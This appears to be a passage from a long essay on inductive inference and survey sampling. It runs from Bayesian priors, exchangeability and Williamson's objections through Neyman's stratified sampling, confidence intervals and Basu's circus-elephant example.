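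One can put that knowledge into the prior. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023) credit the biologist Haldane with the first specific proposal of this kind, in 1932. Applied to ravens, his prior gives the law that all ravens are black a probability of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the possible frequencies. After $n$ black ravens and no others, the law has a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$, so 1,000 black ravens raise it to 99.9%. Even after only ten black ravens, the probability that the next eleven will all be black is 23/24 with Haldane's prior, compared with 1/2 under Laplace's rule.

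Zabell defends giving laws special weight by arguing that leaving it out is not neutral. In an infinite population, the uniform prior gives a law a probability of zero, and no number of black ravens can raise it. This is a good argument against treating the uniform prior as a representation of ignorance, but it does not show that one half is the right figure, or which laws deserve it. Goodman's emeralds illustrate the second problem. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that every emerald examined before New Year's Day will be green, so examining them does not change the ratio of the two probabilities. Someone who expects green emeralds next year must have thought the grue law less likely from the start.

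### Two ways of being ignorant

Laplace's rule treats every *number* of black ravens as equally likely. One could instead treat every *colouring* as equally likely, where a colouring states which individual birds are black. With four ravens there are 16 colourings and five possible numbers:

| Black ravens out of four | Colourings | Probability if colourings are equally likely | Probability if numbers are equally likely |
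|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

If the first three of four ravens are black, only two colourings are still possible, one with a black fourth bird and one without. If all colourings were equally probable at the start, these two still are, and the fourth raven is as likely to be black as not. Suppose instead that every number of black ravens, from zero to four, was equally probable at the start. The colouring with four black birds then had a probability of 1/5, while the one with only the fourth bird not black had a probability of 1/20, because it shared its 1/5 equally with the three other colourings that have three black birds. The odds are therefore four to one that the fourth raven is black, as Laplace's rule requires.

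Making all colourings equally likely treats each raven as the toss of a separate fair coin. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap considers 101 individuals, 100 of them observed. On this assignment, the last one has a probability of one half of having the attribute, whether 100, 50 or none of the others had it. He wrote that to adopt this assignment would be "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He thought that Wittgenstein had adopted it in the *Tractatus*, apparently without working out the consequences.

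Ignorance doesn't determine which assignment to use, because the principle of indifference doesn't specify which alternatives to treat as equally probable. Someone who has never seen a raven has no reason to expect one colouring of the four birds more than another, or one number of black birds more than another. But she can't give all the colourings equal probability and also give all the numbers equal probability, because six colourings have two black birds and only one has four.

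Carnap gave up the principle for reasons of this kind. He still held that logic requires symmetry among individual birds, but he saw no comparable reason to treat the numbers of black birds alike, because they differ in obvious ways. He chose that assignment for its simplicity and its results. It gives the all-black colouring six times the probability of any particular colouring with two black birds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that this built-in preference for uniform worlds allows observed birds to affect the probabilities for unobserved ones.

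The result also depends on the list of colours. Before any birds are observed, Laplace's rule gives the next bird a probability of one half of being black, one half of being white and one half of being brown, which add up to one and a half. The English logician W. E. Johnson avoided this by fixing the number of kinds, $t$, in advance and using $(k+1)/(n+t)$. With three colours, 95 black ravens in 100 give 96/103 instead of 96/102. The change is slight after 100 birds, but before the first, the probability of black is one third instead of one half.

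Johnson and, later, Carnap arrived at a whole family of rules. With two kinds, they have the form

$$\frac{k+c}{n+2c}$$

where $c$ can be any positive number. It is as if the ornithologist had already seen $c$ black ravens and $c$ others before she started. Laplace's rule is the case where $c$ is 1, and as $c$ grows, the rule approaches the fair coin that never learns. After 95 black ravens in 100, somebody using a rule from this family could give the next one any probability between 50% and 95%. Williamson objects that Carnap provides no clear guidance about where in such a range to settle.

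### Exchangeability

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked what all reasonable-looking priors had in common, rather than which one was correct. His answer was *exchangeability*. An ornithologist judges a group of ravens exchangeable if the probability she gives to any pattern of colours depends only on how many of the birds are black, not on which ones. She can judge them exchangeable without believing they are alike, as long as nothing she knows makes any one of them more likely to be black than another, or links the colours of some birds more closely than those of others. Carnap's symmetry requirement is the same condition, although he regarded it as a demand of logic and de Finetti regarded it as an opinion that a person may or may not hold.

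De Finetti's representation theorem for finite populations implies that, if the observer's probabilities are exchangeable, they are exactly what they would be if $K$ had been chosen according to her prior and then $K$ of the $N$ birds had been chosen at random to be black. Given $K$, any 100 ravens are therefore as likely as any other 100 to contain 95 black ones. The hypergeometric formula applies to the birds she happened to see, so she can use Bayes' theorem even though she did not select them at random.

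An ornithologist who judges seen and unseen ravens exchangeable reasons as if their colours had been assigned at random. Her judgement is therefore a subjective equivalent of the fair draw that Ambrose demanded. A lack of evidence of bias, which Campbell and Franklin thought sufficient, supports the formula only if it leads her to judge the ravens exchangeable.

The theorem is best known in its form for sequences that could continue forever. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes exchangeable beliefs as "mixtures of independent coin tossing experiments". The person's probabilities are the same as if each raven were a toss of one coin of unknown bias, with a prior over the possible biases. She need not believe that any such bias exists. Real populations are finite, but this seldom matters. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1980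 that using the infinite version for the first $n$ of $N$ individuals introduces an error of at most $4n/N$. For 100 ravens out of 100,000, this bound is 0.004, so no probability is off by more than 0.4 percentage points.

The assumption of exchangeability lets the ornithologist use the observed frequency to draw conclusions about unobserved birds, but it doesn't determine which conclusions. If she treats each raven's color as a fair coin toss, her probabilities are exchangeable, but seeing black ravens doesn't change her probability that the next one is black. Draws without replacement from an urn known to contain five black balls and five white ones are also exchangeable, but each black ball makes the next *less* likely to be black. To expect unobserved ravens to resemble observed ones, she must also think that a range of population frequencies is possible and not be too sure of any of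 them. Then, as her sample grows, her probabilities concentrate around the observed frequency, and she expects about the same frequency among the remaining ravens.

Zabell calls this a solution to Hume's problem. If a person with a suitably open prior judges past and future cases exchangeable, she has to expect future frequencies to resemble past ones, or her beliefs will be incoherent. This is an advance on asking whether nature is uniform, because it replaces a vague principle with a precise one. But Hume's sceptic can still coherently reject the conclusion, either by continuing to regard the cases as tosses of a fair coin or by refusing to treat tomorrow's ravens as exchangeable with yesterday's.

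There are often good reasons not to judge cases exchangeable. An ornithologist who suspects that mountain ravens are a different colour from valley ravens does not judge the two exchangeable. She thinks a pattern with all the black birds in the valleys is more likely than one with the same number scattered about, so she learns less about the mountains from her valley sample. Similarly, someone who learns from experience will expect green emeralds next year if she judges emeralds exchangeable with respect to green, but blue ones if she judges them exchangeable with respect to grue. If she treats every colouring as equally likely, emeralds are exchangeable in both respects, but she learns nothing about either. Williamson, following the philosopher Donald Gillies, adds that exchangeability is usually appropriate only where people already believe that the outcomes are objectively independent.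 If so, judging ravens or coins exchangeable requires a conclusion about how they behave, which logic alone cannot supply.

### When opinions converge

People who agree about exchangeability may still start with very different priors. The table gives the probability that the next raven is black for several members of the Johnson–Carnap family, when 95% of the ravens in the sample were black:

| Value of $c$ | 100 ravens | 1,000 ravens | 10,000 ravens |
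|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Laplace's rule) | 94.1% | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 87.5% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 65.0% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 52.1% | 65.0% | 87.5% |
| Fair coins | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Everyone with a finite $c$ eventually approaches 95%, but a person whose $c$ is ten times as large needs ten times as many ravens to get equally close.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enumerative Inductions* proves a more general result, which does not depend on the shape of the prior. If nobody initially considers any frequency outside a chosen range around the sample frequency more than, say, twice as plausible as any frequency inside it, Bayes' theorem guarantees a minimum probability, the same for everybody, that the true frequency is in the range. For example, if 400 ravens drawn at random are all black, people who meet this condition must be at least 96.5% confident that more than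 99% of ravens are black. For people whose initial preference may be as strong as 1,000 to 1, the minimum is only 5.2% after 400 black ravens, but 99.99% after 1,600.

So if there is a fixed limit on how lopsided people's priors are, a large enough sample will bring their conclusions close together, but for any given sample, some priors are lopsided enough to outweigh it. If a person treats the color of each of 100,000 ravens as an independent fair coin flip, she considers an even split more probable than all black by a factor with about 30,100 digits. However many black ravens she sees, she will still expect only about half of the rest to be black. Actual samples are also often small. Berger, Bernardo and Sun warn in *Natural Induction* that Bayesian answers for finite populations can be very sensitive to the prior, and that statisticians have reached no consensus about which prior to use.

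Observers can also agree and still be wrong. In the encyclopedia's account, connecting agreement to truth requires a second theorem, Bernoulli's result that a large random sample will probably have nearly the same frequency as the population. If every ornithologist collects ravens in the valleys and treats them as exchangeable with the rest, collecting more birds will bring their estimates closer together, but at the wrong figure.

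### Williamson's way out

Williamson thinks that choosing a different prior would not solve the problem. Suppose someone knows that 17% of 21-year-olds get a cough in the next year, and all they know about Cheesewright is that Cheesewright is 21. Williamson wants a theory that *requires* them to believe to degree 0.17 that Cheesewright will get a cough in the next year. Standard Bayesians take a person's degree of belief given some evidence to be a conditional probability, calculated from a single prior. Williamson argues that this is incompatible with any satisfactory principle of direct inference.

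Suppose a doctor also knows that 97% of 21-year-olds with tuberculosis get a cough. If she learns that Cheesewright has tuberculosis, her degree of belief should be 0.97. If she knows only his age, it should stay at 0.17, since the figure for tuberculosis may have nothing to do with him. If she learns that he does not have tuberculosis, 0.17 again seems natural, because it is the frequency in the narrowest class for which she has a figure. But a probability has to be the average of what it would be with tuberculosis and what it would be without. Writing $s$ for the probability that he has it,

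$$0.17 = 0.97s + 0.17(1-s)$$

which is possible only if $s$ is zero. The doctor would have to be certain that he is free of tuberculosis before anybody had examined him.

The obvious reply is that 0.17 is wrong for someone without tuberculosis. If 1% of 21-year-olds have the disease, the frequency of coughs among the others must be about 16.2%. Williamson accepts the arithmetic but objects that a mischief-maker can always truthfully tell the doctor that *some* set of features makes coughs more common and that Cheesewright doesn't have them all. The doctor must then go below 0.17, although she has no idea how far. A Bayesian can average over all the possibilities, but depending on her prior, the average could be anything. A sensible prior would keep it close to 0.17, but Williamson complains that nothing in the standard theory forces her to have a sensible prior.

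Williamson has a second argument, about single-case chances. Suppose someone believes to degree 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow, because that is the chance of rain, and to degree 0.3, on weak evidence, that Fred's cancer will return. She then learns that either both things will happen or neither will. Williamson thinks the well-founded 0.7 should carry more weight, so that her new degree of belief that both will happen is above one half. But if $a$ is her initial probability that both happen, then her initial probability that neither does is $1 - 0.7 - 0.3 + a$, which is also $a$, so conditioning on what she learned gives exactly one half. A Bayesian may be content with that, but the example does show that a single number for a belief doesn't record how good the evidence for it is.

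Williamson's remedy is for the ornithologist to work out her beliefs afresh each time her evidence changes, instead of deriving them all from one prior. She uses ordinary statistics to infer a range for the frequency of black ravens, and her degree of belief that the next raven is black must lie in that range. Within it, she picks the value closest to one half, on the principle that she should not commit herself further than her evidence demands. For 95 black ravens in 100, one standard method gives a range of about 89% to 98%, so she believes to degree 0.89 that the next one is black. If more is at stake and she insists on a more reliable method, the range widens and her belief drops to about 0.86. Without any evidence, she would treat all colourings as equally likely, as Carnap's unteachable reasoner does. But she can learn, because when evidence arrives she replaces those probabilities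 instead of updating them by conditioning on the evidence.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz had argued in 2019 that no such theory can avoid priors. He imagines that a coin lands heads 30 times in 100 tosses. By direct inference, we would conclude that the coin is biased, with a chance of heads near 30%. Schurz says this is reasonable for someone who thought all biases equally likely, but anyone confident that the coin was fair should attribute the result to luck. Williamson answers that knowing it is a coin is itself evidence that may block the inference, and that his theory can take this evidence into account without a prior over biases. He concedes that exactly what to infer in such a case is an open question.

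Schurz has the stronger argument here. His coin example resembles the factory's barrels, where Bayes' theorem gave a definite answer because the woman knew how common each kind was. Williamson's theory has no comparable method for weighing a sample against prior knowledge, which people who draw samples nearly always have. It does better in the case he designed it for, where the sample is the only evidence. Even then, inferring a range for the population requires some reason to treat the sample as representative. Williamson cites Campbell and Franklin's argument that most large samples are representative, and he acknowledges that a skeptic might still demand a justification for the claim that the sampling was random.

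## What random selection guarantees

Survey statisticians can meet that demand by making the selection random themselves. To do this they need a list of the population, called the *sampling frame*, which is often available for the adults in a town but not for wild ravens. The statistician numbers the $N$ names on the list and uses a lottery machine to pick $n$ different numbers, so that every set of $n$ is equally likely. Each set then has one chance in $\binom{N}{n}$ of being drawn, so the chance of drawing a sample with some feature equals the share of possible samples that have it.

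She gets this result without assuming anything about the townspeople. Bethlehem (2009), in *The rise of survey sampling*, contrasts this approach with that of nineteenth-century statisticians such as Adolphe Quetelet, who treated observed values as random variations around a true value. In modern survey theory, each person's value is fixed and only the draw is random. Bethlehem calls this "man-made randomization", and reasoning that takes all its probabilities from the draw is called *design-based inference*. She still has to trust the lottery machine, and Brown would point out that her reasons for trusting it are inductive. But she can test the machine as often as she likes, and it has no connection with how the townspeople vote.

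### Six samples from four people

Suppose that four people have 1, 2, 3 and 6 children, an average of 3. A statistician who can afford to interview only two of them has six possible samples:

| Sample | Sample average | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 1 and 6 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 and 6 | 4.0 | +1.0 |
| 3 and 6 | 4.5 | +1.5 |

The six averages add up to 18, so their average is 3, the same as the population's. Statisticians call an estimate with this property *unbiased*. None of the six samples gives exactly 3, and two are off by 1.5. Unbiasedness is a property of the method and means only that the errors cancel out over all the samples it could produce. The same result applies to relative frequencies, because a relative frequency is an average in which each person scores 1 for having the attribute and 0 for lacking it.

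The errors cancel because each person is in three of the six samples, so every value counts equally. A person's *inclusion probability* is the chance of being selected, as fixed by the sampling plan. It is one half for everyone in this example and $n/N$ in any simple lottery.

Inclusion probabilities don't have to be equal. Suppose the statistician always interviews the parent of six and uses a lottery to choose one of the other three. The possible sample averages are now 3.5, 4 and 4.5, which are all too high. She can correct for this because she knows each parent's chance of being chosen. The parent chosen by lottery had one chance in three, so she counts that parent three times. The parent of six was certain to be chosen, so she counts that parent once. Her possible estimates of the total number of children are then 9, 12 and 15, which average 12, the correct total.

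Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general rule. Write $y_k$ for person $k$'s value and $\pi_k$ for that person's inclusion probability. The estimate of the population total is

$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{k \text{ in the sample}} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

To see why the estimate is unbiased, let $\delta_k$ be 1 if person $k$ is in the sample and 0 if not, following the textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling*. The estimate is then the sum of $\delta_k y_k/\pi_k$ over the whole population. Only the $\delta_k$ depend on the draw, and the average value of $\delta_k$ over all possible draws is $\pi_k$. When the estimate is averaged over all draws, the $\pi_k$ therefore cancel, leaving the sum of the $y_k$, which is the true total. The proof requires every $\pi_k$ to be known and greater than zero, but the $y_k$ can be any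 numbers.

An unbiased estimate can still be a bad one, as with the coin-tossing machine that released either all the red balls or none of them. To know how widely her estimates will scatter, a statistician also needs the chance that each *pair* of people will enter the sample together. This is a problem for systematic sampling, a popular shortcut that takes, say, every twentieth name on a list from a random starting point. Adjacent names can never both be chosen, so, as *Sample survey theory and methods* points out, she can estimate the scatter only with a model of how the list is ordered.

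### Norway in miniature

The first national sample surveys used deliberate selection rather than lotteries. Anders Kiaer, director of Norway's statistical bureau, presented his "representative method" to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. He wanted his sample to be a small copy of the country. For a survey about a proposed insurance scheme, he used the 1891 census to choose 13 of the 61 cities and 109 of the 498 rural municipalities, with the right balance of farming, forestry, fishing and other districts.

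In the capital, Kiaer sorted the 400 streets into four classes by population. According to Bethlehem, his staff covered every adult on one in twenty of the smallest streets, half the houses on one in ten streets in the next class, every fifth house on a quarter of the streets in the third class, and one house in ten on half of the biggest streets. Each rule works out to about one twentieth of the adults in its class. If a lottery had chosen the streets and houses, everybody's inclusion probability would have been about 1/20. But Kiaer chose the streets himself, to spread them over the city, so one twentieth was the fraction of people he sampled, not each person's probability of being included.

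Most of Kiaer's colleagues objected to sampling of any kind. The Bavarian statistician Georg von Mayr insisted that nobody should calculate what they could observe. Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, recounts that Kiaer eventually admitted he had seriously underestimated how many Norwegians were disabled. A method like his gives no warning of such an error, because it provides no way to estimate how far a sample is likely to be from the true population value.

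Arthur Bowley, an economist and statistician in London, thought he could supply the missing measure of accuracy. In 1906 he argued that good samples could be small, and that the only difficulty was ensuring that "every person or thing has the same chance of inclusion". *Professor A. L. Bowley's Theory of the Representative Method* (Aldrich, 2008) describes how Bowley tested the idea on a list of 3,878 companies' yields. He drew a sample of 400, using the final digits in a table from the *Nautical Almanac* as random numbers. From the sample he calculated that the average for the whole list was practically certain to be between £4 7s. and £5. The average he calculated from all 3,878 yields was £4 15s. 7d.

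He was puzzled that a category with 7.25% of the companies on the list made up only 3.8% of the sample, a gap of nearly three standard deviations. The economist Francis Edgeworth later showed that this was less surprising than it looked, because it was the largest discrepancy among several categories.

Bowley applied the method in Reading in 1912, taking one building in twenty in each street. By the mid-1920s statisticians had accepted sampling but had not agreed on how to do it. A commission of the International Statistical Institute, whose members included Bowley and the Italian statistician Corrado Gini, approved both random selection and *purposive* selection, in which the investigator picks groups that together resemble the whole.

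### Twenty-nine districts of Italy

In 1926, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani needed to keep part of the 1921 Italian census because the original sheets were about to be destroyed. They wanted a sample of about 15% of the data that would represent the country for any later research. They kept all the sheets from 29 of Italy's 214 districts, chosen so that the averages of seven characteristics were almost the same in the sample as in the whole country.

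Gini and Galvani were disappointed with the result. The seven averages agreed, but the averages of other characteristics often did not. Even for the seven characteristics, the values were distributed differently around the average. Gini and Galvani began to doubt whether "a generally representative sample" meant anything precise.

Jerzy Neyman made this survey the central example of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, published as Neyman (1934), *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. He asked when a sample that matches the population on one characteristic, which he called the *control*, will also match it on another. For example, a researcher might use the birth rate as the control when estimating average income. If average income rises or falls with the birth rate in a straight line, districts with the right average birth rate will also have about the right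 average income. If the relation is curved, they may not, because a sample of districts with middling birth rates can have the same average birth rate as a mix of very high and very low ones, but quite different incomes. Neyman plotted income against the birth rate for all of Italy and found that the relation was far from a straight line.

He then invented four populations to show the effect of a bend in the line. Each has nine districts in three groups, with control values of −1, 0 and +1. In the first population, the characteristic he wanted to estimate averages −9, 0 and 9 in the three groups, so the averages lie on a straight line. In the other three, he left the outer groups alone and raised the middle group's average to 3, 6 and 9.

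Neyman listed every sample that contains seven people (or seven units of population) and has the right average for the control. There are seven such samples. From each he calculated two estimates. The purposive estimate is in effect the sample's own average per person, on the assumption that matching the control is enough. The stratified estimate treats the three groups separately. It multiplies the average district total in each group by the number of districts in that group, adds the results, and divides by the whole population. Averaging the sizes of his errors over the seven samples gives this table:

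| Average in the middle group | True population average | Typical error, purposive | Typical error, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (straight line) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.19 |

Each step down the table adds 6 to the total of every middle district, which raises the population average by 1. The same step raises the purposive estimate by 6/7 if the sample contains one middle district and by 12/7 if it contains two, so the estimate moves away from the population average. The stratified estimate always rises by 1, so its error stays the same.

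The stratified estimate is better even in the first row, partly because Neyman built districts with very similar totals within each group, which suits a method based on totals. He said he could easily have constructed an example in which the purposive estimate was more accurate. Both columns use the same seven samples, so the table compares two ways of calculating an estimate, not two ways of drawing a sample. It does establish his point that the purposive estimate depends on an assumption about the shape of a relation, and a researcher who has only the sample usually can't check that assumption.

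### Too few districts

Apart from its purposive selection, the Italian survey also had too small a sample. Although some of its districts had about a million inhabitants, the sample size for judging accuracy was 29, the number of districts. Gini and Galvani had calculated that 29 districts drawn at random would have only about an 8% chance of getting average income right to within 1.5%, and they took this as a reason to choose the districts by hand.

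Neyman replied that their choice of unit had already determined the outcome. He compared them to a gambler who stakes £100 on a single even bet. A gambler who instead makes a hundred £1 bets can be fairly sure of winning or losing no more than £15 or £20. Italy was also divided into 8,354 communes, so they could have sampled the same 15% by taking about 1,250 communes. Neyman suggested choosing some communes at random from every district.

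Brewer (2014), in *Three controversies in the history of survey sampling*, separates these arguments and calls the one about sample size incontrovertible. He is right, which makes the Italian failure weaker evidence against purposive selection than people often think. Nobody compared the 29 chosen districts with 29 drawn at random. Even with so few districts, random selection would have let Gini and Galvani estimate the likely size of their error, because the differences among randomly drawn districts show roughly how far such samples stray from the population.

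Oskar Anderson, who had directed a survey of Bulgarian farms, defended purposive selection in the published discussion. His team had sorted about 5,000 villages into 28 groups and picked 100 whose farms had the right distribution of sizes. He had one month before the farming season and too few staff to send to a thousand villages over mountains and snow. He argued that to estimate the average length of the audience's right arms, it would be better to measure ten people whose left arms were of average length than ten chosen by lot, though choosing people by the colour of their ties would be much less useful.

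Neyman agreed that purposive selection can succeed when a researcher knows that the relation is close and linear, as Anderson believed it was in Bulgaria. On Polish farms, however, income was not linearly related to farm size, so the same method would have given biased estimates. Neyman and Anderson disagreed less about the mathematics than about how often researchers have such knowledge before a survey.

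Later statisticians combined random selection with matching the sample to the population. *Corrado Gini, a pioneer in balanced sampling and inequality theory* (Langel and Tillé, 2011) describes methods that draw at random, with known inclusion probabilities, but only or mainly from samples that match the population on chosen characteristics. The random draw keeps the estimate unbiased or nearly so, even if those characteristics are unrelated to the one under study. If they are related, the match also makes the estimate more precise.

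### Strata, and how many to take from each

Neyman recommended *stratified* sampling, in which the statistician divides the population into groups, or strata, before the draw and holds a separate lottery in each. Giaquinto's ravens, 6,000 black ones in the valleys and 4,000 white ones in the mountains, show how much this can help. If there were a list of them, the percentage of black birds in a simple lottery for 100 would have a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Separate lotteries for 60 valley birds and 40 mountain birds would always give exactly 60% black, because color varies only between the strata and the plan fixes how many birds come from each.

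Real strata are never so uniform, but differences between them no longer add to the error. Poorly chosen strata waste effort but do not bias the result, as long as the statistician samples every stratum and weights each by its size.

Bowley had taken the same fraction of every stratum, which makes the sample a miniature of the population in that respect. Neyman showed that this is usually not the most precise plan. If stratum $h$ has $N_h$ members, and their values have a standard deviation of $S_h$, the best way to divide a sample of $n$ is

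$$n_h = n \times \frac{N_h S_h}{\sum_j N_j S_j}$$

A stratum gets more of the sample if it is larger or if its members differ more from one another. The Russian statistician Alexander Chuprov had published the same rule in 1923, though few people noticed until after Neyman's paper.

Suppose a region has 9,000 small farms, whose incomes have a standard deviation of £10, and 1,000 large ones, whose incomes have a standard deviation of £90. Bowley's rule divides a sample of 200 in proportion to the number of farms in each group, which gives 180 small farms and 20 large ones. Neyman's rule multiplies the number of farms in each group by the group's standard deviation. The products, 9,000 × 10 and 1,000 × 90, are equal, so the sample has 100 farms of each kind. The standard deviation of the estimated average income is £2.10 under Bowley's rule and £1.24 under Neyman's. Bowley's rule would need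 about 560 farms to match the precision of Neyman's 200. Large farms make up half of Neyman's sample but only a tenth of the region's farms. Langel and Tillé conclude from results of this kind that a sample should not aim to be a miniature of the population.

The rule requires a guess at each $S_h$ before the survey. According to Kalton, a wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the weights correct for the unequal chances of selection. Neyman added that a division that suits one question may be bad for another, so he advised sampling the same fraction of every stratum in a survey with many purposes. Equal fractions are also nearly the best choice for most attributes. If a share $p$ of a stratum has the attribute, $S_h$ is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 when $p$ is 50% and 0.4 when $p$ is 20% or 80%. Equal fractions are noticeably worse than the best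 choice only when the attribute is very rare or nearly universal in some strata.

### What the 95% is a percentage of

An estimate needs a margin of error, and Neyman's lecture also introduced English-speaking statisticians to one way of providing it, the *confidence interval*. Before drawing the sample, the statistician fixes a rule that assigns a range to every result the sample could have. The rule has 95% confidence if, whatever the population is like, there is at least a 95% chance of drawing a sample whose range contains the true value.

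He explained it with a bag containing an unknown share of black balls. Somebody draws three balls, putting each back before taking the next, so there are four possible results. Neyman left the limits as symbols, but these ones work:

| Black balls drawn | Statement about the share of black balls in the bag |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is between 0% and 71% |
| 1 | It is between 0.8% and 91% |
| 2 | It is between 9% and 99.2% |
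| 3 | It is between 29% and 100% |

If the bag is 80% black, the rule leads to a false statement only when all three balls are some other colour, which happens 0.8% of the time. If the bag is half black, all four statements are true and the rule can't fail. The chance of a false statement is highest for bags just outside one of the limits, such as one slightly more than 71% black, and even then it is no more than 2.5%. So a person who follows the rule is right at least 97.5% of the time, without needing to know anything about where the bag came from.

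For large random samples, a simple approximate rule based on the bell curve is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times its standard deviation, calculated from the sample. If 100 people in a sample of 1,000 have an attribute, the range is 8.1% to 11.9%. Kuusela (2011), in *Paradigms in Statistical Inference for Finite Populations*, notes that Neyman took the framework of repeated sampling from the statistician R. A. Fisher but dropped any assumption about how values are distributed in the population.

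The 95% is therefore a percentage of draws. The true share is fixed, but the range varies from one draw to another. The rule doesn't imply that there is a 95% probability that the true share is between 8.1% and 11.9%. For example, the woman who drew 61 red balls from one of the factory's barrels gets a range of about 51% to 71%, but given what she knows about the factory, the probability that this range contains the true share is only about 2%.

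After the lecture, Bowley wondered aloud whether Neyman's confidence was a "confidence trick". He wanted to know the chance that the population proportion lay within the limits, and did not think Neyman had given it. He could conclude from a sample only that either the proportion was within the limits or something improbable had happened. To decide between the two, he would have to judge how likely various proportions were before seeing the sample, which Neyman claimed was unnecessary.

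Neyman conceded nearly all of this. He replied that Bowley was asking the same question as Bayes, and that simple algebra shows its answer depends on the probabilities one starts with. Anyone who insists on that question, he said, "certainly cannot go any further" than earlier writers had. He even agreed that someone who has drawn three black balls can't say any more about that particular bag than Bowley had said. But Neyman was asking how often a person will be wrong if she always follows a certain rule. His example of a suitable user was a seed-testing station, which examines one batch after another and can promise that no more than 5% of its statements will be false.

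Fisher also objected in the same discussion that Neyman's method allows different rules with the same guarantee, and that these rules can give different ranges for the same sample. This is harmless if the 95% describes the rules, but it would be a serious problem if the 95% were the probability that each range contains the true value, because the ranges might be inconsistent with one another.

Bowley was right about what most people want from a survey, but as Neyman correctly argued, nobody can have it without prior probabilities. In Hacking's terms, Neyman openly settled for being usually right. This was still useful because he showed how to be right as often as one likes when there is a list of the population. For example, a station can limit its errors to 1% of cases by using wider ranges or larger samples.

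Neyman also redefined "representative", which Kiaer had used to describe a sample that looks like its population. Neyman called a sampling *method* representative if it makes confidence intervals possible "irrespectively of the unknown properties of the population studied". Purposive selection does not meet this definition, even when it produces an excellent sample.

### People who are not on the list

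A representative method can produce an unrepresentative sample. A simple lottery among Giaquinto's ravens could select 100 valley birds. This would rarely happen, but its rarity doesn't help someone who has drawn such a sample. Pfeffermann (2023), in *Comments on "Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling"*, says that even probability samples are practically never representative. This is true if "representative" has Kiaer's meaning, and it doesn't conflict with anything Neyman proved. Critics such as Debabrata Basu and Richard Royall later asked whether the way a sample was drawn should still matter once the data are in hand.

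Kalton sets out four conditions for this guarantee. The list must cover the whole population, every member must have a known chance of selection above zero, everyone selected must respond, and the analysis must use weights if the chances were unequal. The statistician controls the chances of selection and the weighting, but coverage depends on the quality of the list, and response depends on the people she tries to interview.

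Suppose a town's list leaves out a tenth of its adults, mostly people who have recently moved. Of those on the list 60% voted, but only 20% of those missing from it did, so turnout among all adults was 56%. Perfectly random samples from the list will produce estimates centred on 60%. With a sample of 1,000, the 95% range contains 56% in only about 27% of draws. With a sample of 10,000 it practically never does, because the range is narrower but still centred near 60%. The margin of error doesn't reflect this problem, since it is calculated only from differences among people on the list.

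Refusals have a similar effect when the people who refuse differ from those who answer. They also undermine the Horvitz–Thompson formula, because a person's chance of contributing an answer is the chance of being drawn multiplied by the chance of agreeing to take part, and the statistician knows only the first.

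## Whether the method of selection matters once the data are in

Suppose the list is complete, everybody answers, and the statistician knows each person's chance of selection. Survey statisticians still disagree about what she should do with those chances once she has her data. In design-based inference, the chances determine both the weight each answer gets and the margin of error. Critics of this approach reply that she drew only one of the possible samples and knows who is in it, so they see no reason why the chance of having drawn other people should affect what she can infer from the answers she has.

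The Indian statistician Debabrata Basu pressed this objection in a 1971 essay, reprinted in *Selected Works of Debabrata Basu* (DasGupta 2011). Basu separated survey data into the labels, which record who is in the sample, and the values the surveyor observes for those people. In an ordinary lottery, the sampling plan fixes the probabilities of the labels whatever the values are, so the surveyor learns nothing about anyone's value from the labels alone. Statisticians call a quantity with this property *ancillary*.

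There is a good case for treating the outcome of an ancillary event as settled. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a pollster interviews 100 people or 10,000. If opinion is evenly divided, her margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 people and one point with 10,000. After the toss, she should report the margin for the poll she conducted, not an average of the two. Basu applied this rule, called the *conditionality principle*, to the random selection of the sample.

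### Fifty elephants

Basu's best-known argument is a story about a circus owner who needs a rough figure for the total weight of his 50 elephants and is willing to weigh only one (Basu 1971, *The Circus Example*). Three years ago, an elephant called Sambo had the average weight for the herd, and the trainer thinks he still does, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician is horrified because this method is biased, and they compromise on a lottery that gives Sambo 99 chances in 100 and each of the other 49 elephants one chance in 4,900.

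The owner is pleased when the lottery picks Sambo, until the statistician explains the Horvitz–Thompson formula. It divides Sambo's weight by his chance of selection, so the estimated weight of the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the lottery had picked Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

The method really is unbiased. Write $y_S$ for Sambo's weight and $y_j$ for the weight of each other elephant. The average estimate over all draws is

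$$\frac{99}{100}\times\frac{100}{99}\,y_S+\sum_{j\neq S}\frac{1}{4{,}900}\times 4{,}900\,y_j = y_S+\sum_{j\neq S}y_j$$

which is the total weight of the herd. But suppose that every elephant weighs four tonnes, so that the total is 200. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes in 99 draws out of 100 and 19,600 tonnes in the other one. These average 200, yet as Welsh (2011), in *Basu on Survey Sampling*, points out, the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample.

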